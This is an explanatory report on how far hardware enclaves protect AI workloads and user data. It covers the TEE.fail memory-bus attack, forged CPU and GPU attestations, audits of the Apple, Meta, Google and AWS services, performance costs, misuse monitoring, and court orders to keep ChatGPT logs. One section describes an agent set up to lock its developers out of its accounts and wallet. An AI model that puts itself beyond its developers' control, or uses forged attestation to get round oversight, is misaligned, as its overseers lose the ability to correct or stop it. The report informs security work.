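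The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system, which an operator already has. The listening device covers only one memory channel, and an Intel server with TDX has at least 16, so the researchers changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also emptied the processor's caches to force data out to memory, and stopped the enclave at precise moments.

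Their main target was a key that produces digital signatures. For each signature, the software chooses a secret random number *k* and multiplies a fixed public point *P* on an elliptic curve by *k*. A common shortcut makes this faster, and the attack exploits it:

1. The software calculates a table of small multiples of *P*. If it processes *k* in groups of 4 bits, the table has 16 entries.
2. For each group of bits, it copies the matching entry into a working area of memory.
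3. The attacker has built a dictionary of the ciphertexts that the 16 entries produce. Because the encryption is deterministic, the ciphertext in the working area matches one of them.
4. The match reveals which entry the software used, and so 4 bits of *k*. A 256-bit *k* takes 64 such matches.

The attacker never decrypts the memory. Once they have *k*, ordinary algebra gives them the private key. A signature consists of two numbers, *r* and *s*, with

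*s* = (*z* + *r* × *d*) / *k*,

where *z* is a hash of the signed message and *d* is the private key. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed public number. The attacker knows everything except *d*, so

*d* = (*s* × *k* − *z*) / *r*.

Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only a single signature to recover a key this way.

### One stolen Intel key and a borrowed GPU report

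The researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from an Intel server. This key certifies the keys that sign a machine's attestations, and both SGX and TDX depend on it. The server's attestation status was "UpToDate", so even a customer who required the newest firmware would have accepted it.

With the stolen key, the researchers could certify their own signing keys and sign any report they liked. The program named in the report could run outside an enclave on any computer, even one with another company's processor, and the customer's verifier would still identify the computer as a fully patched Intel machine running the approved software. The BadFuse attack gives an attacker similar power over AMD's Milan processors without having to open the server.

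A customer with an AI workload normally also requests an attestation report from the GPU. The researchers exploited a gap in NVIDIA's design. The report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode, but not which virtual machine is using it. Only the CPU's attestation verifies the software that checks the GPU, so if an attacker can forge that attestation, nothing connects the GPU's report to the customer's workload.

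The researchers therefore obtained a valid attestation report from a GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. They tested this with dstack, Phala Network's tool for running applications in confidential virtual machines. Two applications, a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without enclave protection. A user of that chat service would have seen apparent proof that their chats were private, even though the operator could read every prompt.

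TEE.fail undermined the customer's evidence about where a workload runs, but it did not break the GPU's isolation or extract any secret from an NVIDIA chip. For a lab protecting its weights, this could be just as bad as broken isolation, because a forged Intel report could also cause the lab's key store to release the key to the weights.

### Secrets the attack can take without an attestation key

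The same method works on other secrets in memory, so protecting Intel's attestation key would not be enough. Chuang and colleagues showed this on a copy of a node in Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep transactions private. They took the node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key that all the nodes share.

The researchers also attacked AMD's Zen 5 processors, whose ciphertext hiding does not protect against a device attached to the memory bus. They recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's programmers had written this code so that its running time would not depend on the key, but that did not prevent the attack, which uses the encrypted data rather than timing.

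The AMD result is narrower than the Intel one because AMD's Secure Processor signs attestations itself, and the researchers did not extract its key. But an operator who obtained a web service's private key could still carry out the relay attacks that formal analysis had found against connections.

BuilderNet is a group of companies that assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. Its members use TDX so that none can see or exploit the others' pending transactions. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated that a dishonest member with a forged attestation could read those transactions and trade ahead of them without being detected. They carried out all their attacks on copies of these systems.

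### Whether physical attacks are in scope

The chip makers did not dispute that the attacks work. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms concerned and leaves unchanged the position Intel set out in 2021. Intel did not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and it advised customers to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected.

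AMD told Goodin that SEV-SNP can protect against someone who removes memory modules and reads them later, but not against someone who taps the bus while a virtual machine runs. But AMD did patch BadRAM, which used altered memory modules, probably because firmware could detect those modules and software alone could sometimes carry out the attack. Battering RAM then restored the same kind of access, and AMD declined to respond.

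Chuang and colleagues object to this scope, arguing that server enclaves depend on the operator for physical security, while many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an enclave as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. That separation is lost if the party that runs the chip can also defeat its security with $1,000 of equipment.

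Goodin found that more than a dozen organizations had described enclaves in confusing, misleading or false terms. NVIDIA had claimed protection against anyone with physical access to the servers. Anthropic had written that enclaves include protections against physical attacks, in a post about using them for chat sessions. Meta responded that extra defenses in its WhatsApp service would stop an attacker from impersonating its servers, but it did not dispute that TEE.fail could extract secrets from the AMD enclave.

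The chip makers are right that their technical documents list physical attacks as out of scope, but that exclusion removes much of an enclave's value for a customer whose main worry is the operator. Large cloud companies guard their buildings well, which makes an attack by a single technician much harder. But the guards work for the company and would not stop an attack that its management ordered. Goodin adds that it is unclear whether a government could compel a cloud company to attack its own enclaves.

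The risk is greatest where an outsider supplies the machine. A customer who rents a server through an open network may not know who has it. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that users can't tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or an attacker's basement. A lab that installs its model at a customer's site also faces this risk, but it knows which customer could attach a device to the server.

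### Stronger memory protection

Only a chip that resists these attacks would reduce the need to trust the operator. The first version of SGX came close, but Intel gave up its stronger encryption so that SGX could cover the much larger memories of servers. Intel told Goodin that fully protecting memory against physical attacks would require significant trade-offs in cost.

Intel offers a partial defense, called cryptographic integrity mode, on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. The processor stores a check value with each block of data, which Intel says is 29 bits long. If an attacker changes the ciphertext without knowing the key, the chance that the old check value still matches is about 1 in 537 million. Intel says this mode helps against attacks like Battering RAM.

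It should not stop TEE.fail, which only reads traffic on the memory bus and leaves every check value intact. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change the encryption circuits of existing processors. The researchers therefore expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Software can make eavesdropping on memory harder. TEE.fail suggests placing a changing 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data, so that each 128-bit block of ciphertext looks different each time the program writes it. Protecting the data this way no longer depends on the operator's goodwill, but it doubles the memory the data needs. That is practical for a few signing keys, but the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example would need 280 GB. The weights don't change while the model runs, however, so they reveal less through repetition. Developers would also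 have to rewrite their programs, and the method would not prevent an attacker from altering memory.

### Lists of approved chips

A customer can refuse chips whose location it does not know. After WireTap, Secret Network stopped accepting new machines and limited itself to a list of known operators. A key store can similarly accept only listed processors, which also partly defends against stolen Milan seeds.

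The list removes the need to trust strangers, but someone has to decide which chips belong on it. The operators of those chips can still physically open their own servers, so customers have to trust them as they would without enclaves. For Secret Network, the change also gave up part of the original idea, that anyone could join because the hardware would prevent them from cheating.

### Proof of who has the machine

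Several newer schemes let a customer's verifier automatically check who is responsible for a server. Intel's version, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The verifier compares the machine's identity in the statement with the one in the attestation. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) acknowledge in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* that a statement is only as trustworthy as its signer, who may not be the owner. The July 2026 draft has no direct way to revoke an individual statement. Intel's tool makes statements valid for five years by default, but the researchers recommend shorter periods. If the server is sold, a factory reset gives it a new identity, so the old statement no longer matches.

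Another scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), relies on trust in both the chip maker and the data center. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* presents it as a way to extend attestation to the hardware of a trusted data center. DCEA links the enclave to a trusted platform module on the host, and the cloud company vouches for that module.

*TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, compares these schemes and proposes its own:

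| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's cloud signing keys (VLEK) | AMD, for cloud companies registered with it | Works only on AMD chips and mainly for cloud companies |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | Whoever signs the statement | Works only on Intel chips |
| DCEA | The cloud company, through a trusted platform module | Takes 300 to 550 milliseconds and adds the module's own weaknesses |
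| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organizations that keep a shared public register | Registration is costly and needs a majority vote |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization that manages its own machines | Depends on that organization's physical security |

The Proof of Cloud Alliance spreads trust most widely. Its members record where each chip is located, using evidence such as site visits and tamper-evident radio tags. To register a false location, a dishonest operator would have to deceive or win over several organizations. But a visit only shows where a server was that day, and afterwards the customer depends on the tags and on the operator's staff to keep attackers away from the server.

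### TEE Anchor

TEE Anchor uses the identifier that chip makers build into each processor. Suppose a lab wants to release the key to its weights only to servers that a certain cloud company manages:

1. The cloud company reads each processor's identifier from evidence that the chip maker has signed.
2. It issues a certificate for that identifier, much as a company issues staff badges.
3. When a server requests the key, the lab's key store first checks the attestation in the usual way.
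4. The key store then compares the identifier in the attestation evidence with the one in the cloud company's certificate, and releases the key only if they match.

The scheme also defeats an attacker who has stolen an attestation key from a machine elsewhere. The chip maker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from, and the cloud company has not issued a certificate for that chip. If the cloud company sells a server or suspects tampering, it can revoke its own certificate for the server's chip without waiting for the chip maker.

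In tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. On Intel TDX, that added 36% to the time it takes to verify an attestation, which would hardly matter when a server needs the key only at startup. The prototype supports Intel, AMD and Arm designs, but the researcher tested the Arm version on an emulator because no production hardware was available.

An attacker could still extract a server's attestation key and then sell the server to a reputable cloud company, which would issue a certificate for the compromised chip. On Intel machines, the company can reduce this risk by resetting the platform's identity when it installs the server. *TEE Anchor* lists resettable identifiers as future work.

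The scheme doesn't cover attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines, and leaves the organization to stop them. It therefore narrows the question from whether anyone could have tampered with a server to whether the organization could have. This is useful to a lab that trusts a large cloud company but fears impostors. The lab must still rely on the company's word, guards and contract to rule out tampering by the company.

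*TEE Anchor* calls waiting for robust hardware fixes unrealistic as of 2026, so proofs of ownership are likely to remain the main response for now. These proofs help least when the operator is the suspected attacker. If a lab's model runs in a hospital's server room, for example, a valid certificate would confirm that the hospital has the machine, which the lab already knew and which was its reason for using an enclave.

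## Services that run AI in enclaves: audits and measured costs

Apple, Meta and Google run public AI services on protected hardware. None of them can prove to a user that its staff have never opened a server. Apple and Meta therefore also try to make it hard to find a particular person's data, even on a compromised machine.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system that has no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging. Staff see only a fixed set of measurements that Apple approved in advance, and they cannot log in to a server to find out why it failed.

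A request goes through these steps:

1. The user's device asks Apple's load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, for a small group of available servers. The load balancer does not know who is asking.
2. The device checks that each server's attestation matches software in a public log. It encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it.
3. The device adds a single-use credential, which shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
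4. A relay that belongs to another company passes the request on and hides the device's network address from Apple.
5. A server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

Someone who physically broke into one of Apple's servers would receive only a small share of all requests and could not direct a chosen person's requests to it. Each server creates a new disk encryption key whenever it restarts and keeps no copy of the old one, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before it seals a server, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data center.

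Apple still has a great deal of control. It designs the chips, signs the software, and certifies and runs the servers, so a user who distrusts Apple cannot get evidence from a separate chip maker. The main outside check is the public log. Apple promises to publish each software version within 90 days of logging it, so it could in principle run a harmful version for most of that time before researchers could examine it, but the log entry would remain as evidence. Apple can also stop the service at any time.

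Researchers can study Apple's Private Cloud Compute software in a simulated server that runs on a Mac. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists rewards of up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with full permissions, and up to $250,000 for one that obtains users' request data.

Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* reports that a researcher at Sentry Security earned $150,000 for finding a flaw in how the servers start. The first program to run downloads and unpacks software packages, but it did not properly check the file names inside them, so a malicious package could place files outside its own folder. The researcher used this to add a settings file for a logging service, which then sent its records to the researcher's computer. The records included the app that made each request, the number of tokens in the request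 and how long the answer took.

Attestation did not expose the change because it covered the installed software but not the files on the server's writable disk. Apple has fixed the flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, says an attacker would need a privileged position in the network. The researcher used only the simulated server, so the experiment does not show that any real user's data leaked.

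### Private Cloud Compute on Google's machines

In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centers, so Google now operates some of the service's machines. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the new version of Siri uses a custom Gemini model and NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the servers combine NVIDIA's confidential mode with Intel TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple still decides what runs on them, because its devices accept only software that Apple has approved.

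Apple uses a confidential virtual machine to keep Google's host software out, and also requires that software to be open to inspection and to give administrators no privileged access. Google Cloud says the two companies developed an open-source version of the host software for this purpose. These requirements should help against attacks such as TDXRay, in which the host monitors a guest's memory accesses, because an attacker would first have to replace or break into the approved host software.

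Apple takes two other measures against stolen attestation keys and tampered hardware. It keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the service, and entries cannot be removed. It also requires components that could leak user data to have attestation based on chips from at least two independent vendors, so a key stolen from an Intel processor, as in the TEE.fail experiment, would not be enough to impersonate a server. Someone with lasting physical access to a listed machine might still attack both chips, but that is considerably harder.

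Apple said in June that it would phase in these protections over the summer and publish more technical detail later in the year. Its announcement therefore describes the intended design, which may differ from what protected the first users.

### Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that Meta cannot read them, but an AI model needs readable text to summarize them. Meta addresses this with Private Processing, which runs the model in AMD confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes anonymous credentials and an outside relay that work much like Apple's. Fastly runs the relay, and Cloudflare keeps the log of approved software.

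Meta says in its white paper that it has disabled remote login on production machines. Filters inside the measured software restrict which log entries can leave the enclave. The service keeps no KV cache after a request, and the user's phone resends the conversation history with each new one. The operator therefore has no stored conversations to copy later.

Meta writes the software, runs the machines, and can refuse service at any time. It keeps the model weights and system prompts secret but records their hashes in a log. This makes it hard for Meta to give one user a different model unnoticed, but outsiders cannot examine how the logged model behaves. Cloudflare maintains the log as a plain list, without the tree of hashes that would make changes easier for outsiders to detect. The H100's connections to other GPUs are unencrypted. Meta says that their high speed and the lack of commercial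 tapping equipment partly protect them.

Two security companies examined the service for Meta. One of them, NCC Group, began its review in January 2025 and says in its *Public Report* (2025) that the work consisted mainly of reading source code. CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks* says the review took 115 person-days and that the reviewers approved of the overall privacy design but warned about critical dependencies and remaining ways to attack it. *Writing Help*, from heise online, reports 21 findings.

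Trail of Bits spent 12 weeks on the other audit. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. One was the reusable attestation described earlier. Three others show how an operator's employee could have defeated the enclave without breaking the chip:

| Problem | What an attacker could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The enclave loaded settings after the chip had taken its measurement | Use a setting to load malicious code that copied every message, while attestation stayed valid | Restrict the characters in settings and reject dangerous ones |
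| The measurement left out the tables that describe the machine's hardware | Invent a device that could read and write protected memory | Use a startup program that verifies the tables |
| The WhatsApp app believed the firmware version stated in the attestation report | Run old, vulnerable firmware and claim to have the newest | Check the version against AMD's signed certificate |

The last of these mistakes would have made AMD's system of separate keys for each firmware version ineffective, because it works only if the verifier looks at the certificate. Some of the less severe findings concerned anonymity. For example, a server that gave one user a different encryption key could later recognize that user's requests by the key.

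Trail of Bits says that Meta fully fixed 16 issues before launch and partly fixed four. Meta left eight minor ones unfixed and explained why. This is good evidence that the audit improved the service, but much weaker evidence that few problems remain, since researchers later found the relay weakness that the auditors had missed. Meta also plans to release new versions of the enclave's basic software weekly. An audit from 2025 is therefore little help in judging whether later versions have new flaws, and users depend on researchers continuing to examine them. Meta offers those versions to "eligible" researchers.

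### Google's Private AI Compute and smaller services

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run Gemini models for features on phones. In its technical brief, Google describes servers that check one another's attestations and encrypt the traffic between them, so that users' data should be readable only inside the protected group of servers. The service runs mainly on AI chips that Google designs, and Google also writes the software and runs the data centers.

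NCC Group also reviewed this service and lists the review under 2025 in its *Reports*. The reviewers found that timing could sometimes reveal a user behind the relay that hides network addresses, a risk Google considered low. They also found three flaws in the attestation system that could, among other effects, interrupt the service, and Google said it was working on fixes. They concluded that the design strongly limits exposure of users' data unless Google as an organization decides to expose it. The same reservation applies to Apple's own data centers and to Meta.

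Smaller companies, such as Tinfoil and Edgeless Systems, sell access to open-weight models in enclaves. Because the weights are public, a customer can in principle check the exact model as well as the software around it. But these services rely on shared components, so one flaw can affect several of them. Trail of Bits found such a flaw in confidential computing systems that used LUKS2, a common disk-encryption format for Linux. An operator, or anyone else with access to the disks, could extract or change confidential data.

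### AWS Nitro and its audit

AWS's Nitro system, which runs most of its rented virtual machines, instead moves storage, networking and management from the main processor to separate cards and reduces the hypervisor to a minimum. AWS says its employees cannot log in to the host and that none of the commands available to them can read a customer's data. It repeats this promise in its service terms.

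NCC Group reviewed these claims for AWS and, in a 2023 report, found no gaps in the design that would contradict them. This is useful evidence, because a single forgotten maintenance login would have made the claims false. But the review assessed only the design, so it could not establish that every machine in every AWS data center follows it, or that AWS will never change it. A customer who rents an ordinary virtual machine cannot independently check either point.

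AWS offers attestation with Nitro Enclaves, which isolate a program from the rest of a customer's virtual machine. They protect less against AWS than against the customer's own administrators, because AWS's own hardware and software sign the attestation. Trail of Bits examined Nitro Enclaves and described possible bugs that could compromise them. In December 2025, AWS announced a new isolation component for its Graviton5 processors, with mathematical proofs that it keeps customers' virtual machines separate. Such proofs can rule out many programming errors, but the customer still has to trust AWS to install the proven version.

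### Agents that lock out their developers

In the services described so far, the company that writes the software can always replace it. Some developers have tried to give up that power. In October 2024, the AI company Nous Research and Flashbots, which studies the Ethereum blockchain, described an agent that ran in an Intel TDX enclave and had its own X account and cryptocurrency wallet. Its program changed the account's passwords and created the wallet's key in protected memory, so the developers could no longer post as the agent or spend its money. Others could use attestation to check that the program had no hidden way to let the developers back in. The lockout was temporary because the program would release the passwords after a set time.

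Several parties could still stop such an agent. Whoever runs the server can cut the power, and X can suspend the account. If the enclave calls a language model hosted elsewhere, the model's host can refuse the requests. It can also read them and change the answers, which would give it more influence over the agent than the locked-out developers have.

A loss of power stops the agent and can also make its money permanently inaccessible, if the only copy of the wallet's key is in protected memory. The developers can repair a bug only if the program accepts updates, and then whoever approves the updates can change the agent.

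Outsiders also need to be sure that the developers are locked out. Using an attestation key stolen as in the TEE.fail attack, developers could run the agent on an ordinary computer, keep its passwords and still present a valid attestation. Later systems such as Omega have the more conventional goal of protecting an agent from the cloud company that hosts it.

### How much speed confidential mode costs

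In recent measurements, running AI in an enclave reduced a GPU's output by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's subsidiary Anonym, tested two models on a rented Google server for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. The enclave reduced throughput by 15% and 17%. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed instead of the normal one.

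Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low overhead, but they compared both modes on the same machine and published unfavorable results too. Schambach and colleagues used an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and measured the time between tokens.

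| Study | GPUs and model | Workload | Effect of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 10 requests per second | 15% fewer tokens per second |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests per second | 17% fewer tokens per second |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters | Batches of 1 to 64 requests | 74% longer between tokens, falling to 35% for larger batches |
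| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 16 to 64 requests at once | 34% to 39% fewer tokens per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | 1 to 32 requests at once | Less than 1% fewer tokens per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 with 229 billion parameters | 32 requests at once, long answers | 1.5% fewer tokens per second |
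| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, the same model | The same | About 3% fewer tokens per second |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, training models of 41 to 43 billion parameters | Three training setups | Each step takes 11% to 24% longer |

In Wang and colleagues' tests with standard software, the Blackwell B200 lost more than twice as much performance in confidential mode as the older Hopper H100. The studies in the table also used different models and workloads, so each row mainly shows the performance loss for one setup. The table therefore does not show that Blackwell GPUs are inherently faster than Hopper GPUs in confidential mode.

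Average losses can understate the effect on a busy service. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 could handle at most 1.01 requests per second in normal mode and 0.84 in confidential mode. With 32 requests in progress, only the confidential server was full, and its typical wait for the first word of an answer was 20.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 seconds on the normal server. When both were full, the difference shrank to about 10%. The researchers suggest starting with 15% to 25% extra capacity and then testing with real traffic.

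### Why the loss varies

The GPU's calculations themselves take almost no longer in confidential mode. The delays arise when data or commands enter or leave the chip.

To produce one token for each request in a batch, the processor sends the GPU a series of commands. Asad and Grunseid found that each command took 3.45 microseconds (millionths of a second) in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the processor and the GPU have to encrypt it and check it. A model with 9 billion parameters needed about 185 commands per step, which adds roughly

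185 × 12 microseconds = 2.2 milliseconds.

With eight requests in the batch, a step normally took 4.5 milliseconds, and the added delay cut output by a third. The delay stays about the same when steps take longer, so it would reduce output by only about 5% if a larger model or batch needed 45 milliseconds per step. Developers can also record the commands in advance and send them as one package, which cut the slowdown from 141% to 4% in a simplified test.

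A second delay comes from fetching the finished tokens. Standard software fetches them while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for the encrypted transfer, leaving the GPU idle. With 64 requests at once, GPU use fell from 74% to 57%. Asad and Grunseid moved the transfer to a background task, which removed nearly all of the loss on a single GPU. This change was not yet standard in common inference software.

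Models that need several GPUs also slow down because Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic between them. Direct transfers between GPUs were 11% to 18% slower. The effect on the whole service depends on how much time the GPUs spend exchanging data. If transfers make up a fifth of each step and take 15% longer, the step takes 3% longer.

The loss therefore depends partly on how engineers divide the model among GPUs. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the calculations within each layer and have to combine their results every time. When Asad and Grunseid used this for part of MiniMax-M2.7, the loss rose from 9% for prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for 32,000. They divided a larger model, with 397 billion parameters, so that the GPUs did not have to combine results this way, and its loss fell from 11% to 2% over the same range.

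Long answers also reduce the loss. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, because they handle many tokens at once. They then produce the answer one token at a time and exchange little. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. A service that sorts emails with one-word replies would therefore have a larger loss than one that writes reports.

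These effects may explain why Wang and colleagues' larger model lost slightly more than the smaller one. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, fewer than Mistral-7B, so fixed delays would take up a larger share of its processing time. The researchers did not measure the causes, so this explanation is a guess.

Starting a model takes longer too. Asad and Grunseid measured transfers from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 GB per second in confidential mode and 51.6 in normal mode. At those speeds, the 140 GB of weights in the earlier example would take 40 seconds to load instead of about 3. The delay hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it slows down one that often switches between models.

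Protecting against side channels can slow a service further. In *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a standard method of hiding the tokenizer's memory accesses made the tokenizer 19 times slower and tripled the average wait for the first token. The paper's own system keeps several copies of the tokenizer's tables in different random orders, and reshuffles one in the background while others are in use. On an Intel server with an H100, this brought the wait back to normal for three of the four models tested with prompts of realistic length. The host can still see how long a prompt is.

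### Hiding prompts while watching for misuse

AI companies usually look for misuse by running classifiers, which are models that flag suspicious conversations, and having staff read some of the flagged conversations. Microsoft and AWS both allow for this review. If a service hides prompts from everyone, its staff cannot read flagged conversations.

The conflict is smaller if the enclave only has to keep out the cloud company. A lab that rents machines could run its classifiers in the enclave and encrypt flagged conversations so that only its own reviewers can read them. The lab could then monitor its users as before without revealing anything to the cloud company. The conflict is harder to resolve if a user wants to keep the lab out as well.

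Meta's service runs its classifiers inside the enclave, and Meta has tried to prevent outsiders from inferring their verdicts. The design also hides the amount of traffic to each classifier, which could reveal something even if the contents were encrypted. The public log has entries for the thresholds the checks use and for a database they rely on, so Meta cannot change either without leaving a trace. NCC Group's review also covered an "Output Guard", a second language model that checks the first one's answers. Anonymous credentials limit each user's request rate without revealing the user's identity to Meta.

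These filters can block an individual answer, but they cannot fully replace human review. Because the service keeps no history, they would probably miss someone who splits a harmful project into many harmless-looking requests over several days. Meta also cannot collect its classifiers' mistakes to improve the next version, so it has to rely on test data, user reports and its own attempts to get past the filters.

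That may be acceptable for summarizing family chats. A model that could help someone attack a computer network is more dangerous, and Anthropic insists on human review for its Fable models, which suggests that it does not consider automatic filters sufficient for that risk.

As a compromise, an enclave could release a conversation to reviewers only when a published rule applies, and users could verify the rule through attestation. But users would have to accept false alarms, and a vague rule could release far more than they expected. Publishing the classifier would also let attackers practice against it until they found a wording it missed.

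### Whether leading labs run their largest models this way

Some leading companies run advanced models in enclaves. Lee and colleagues list Microsoft, Meta and Google as deploying confidential inference on a large scale. Apple says it uses Google's machines for its most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use. But a company can run one service in enclaves and the others on ordinary servers, and Private Processing and Private AI Compute each cover only certain features.

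It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic protect their largest models with enclaves. Anthropic has published a detailed design with Pattern Labs, which shows interest but does not establish that the design is in use. Bedrock allows human review of Claude Fable 5 prompts, so those prompts are not hidden from the operator. The weights could still be in an enclave, because an enclave can protect them while its software passes prompts to reviewers.

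Model size is another obstacle. The largest model in Asad and Grunseid's tests had 397 billion parameters and fitted on one server, while the largest models of 2025 had up to a few trillion. Large services also often process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, which requires moving the KV cache between them quickly. On the B200, confidential mode blocks the direct path between a GPU and the network, so the data must go through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows a service. They expect a newer standard for secure device connections to restore the direct path, but the chips and drivers they tested did not yet support it.

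## Cases in which promises about stored data were tested

Most people who use the largest AI models cannot check whether an enclave protects their chats, so they rely on promises in contracts and published policies. Since 2025, a copyright lawsuit and a bankruptcy have tested several of these promises, and a Microsoft executive has admitted under oath that the company could not guarantee it would keep another.

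### What providers promise

AI and cloud companies commonly promise not to train models on customers' data, to delete the data after a set time, and to limit which employees can see it. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) describes OpenAI's versions of these promises. OpenAI does not train its models on business customers' data by default, and consumers can choose in their settings whether it trains on theirs. When a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Some business customers have a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the model's answers.

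OpenAI's promise to delete chats has an exception for those it must keep "for legal or security reasons". Other providers make exceptions for safety. Microsoft and AWS, for example, allow human review. A provider can therefore keep a chat longer than the user expected, or let an employee read it, without breaking the contract.

Contracts also limit how much a customer can recover after a breach. OpenAI's consumer terms of use, as revised in December 2024, cap its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, however sensitive the chats were, unless local law overrides the cap.

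### A court order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. OpenAI was still deleting chats when users asked it to. On May 13, 2025, the magistrate judge handling the evidence ordered OpenAI to preserve "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*).

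The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider, writing that the order forced it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. But the exception for legal reasons probably meant that users had no claim against OpenAI for keeping their chats.

Wang kept the order in place. At a hearing on May 27, Wang gave assurances that the order was "not forever" and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that Stein considered it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

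The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to most customers of OpenAI's API, but not to the Enterprise and Edu versions. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months, but in October it was still storing some data from April to September. The data goes back to April probably because chats that users had deleted in the second half of that month were still in their 30-day waiting period when Wang issued the order. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data.

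Customers with zero data retention were unaffected because, according to Lightcap, OpenAI had stored nothing that it could preserve. Not storing data is therefore safer than promising to delete it later. But zero data retention is also a promise, because customers cannot see whether OpenAI's servers save copies of their prompts.

### Twenty million chats for the plaintiffs

Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, reports that the publishers next requested 120 million logs of ordinary users' conversations. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample for keywords and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' works.

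Wang rejected this proposal in November, and Stein affirmed the decision on January 5, 2026. OpenAI had argued that the other chats were irrelevant. The judges disagreed because OpenAI's fair use defense depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original articles, and chats on all kinds of subjects could help show whether they do.

Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found three safeguards sufficient. The sample was small compared with the tens of billions of logs OpenAI had preserved, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted how the plaintiffs could use the material. Stein also distinguished ChatGPT's users from the subjects of a wiretap, because the users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. Lee doubts that removing names is always enough, because whether it works depends on what a person told the chatbot.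 For example, someone who describes a rare illness and a job in a small town might be recognizable without a name.

OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) says the sample consists of randomly chosen consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. The Times' outside lawyers and their technical consultants would be able to read them. The period ended months before Wang's first order, so most of the chats were probably ones OpenAI had kept in the normal course of business. Users who had never deleted anything were therefore the most exposed.

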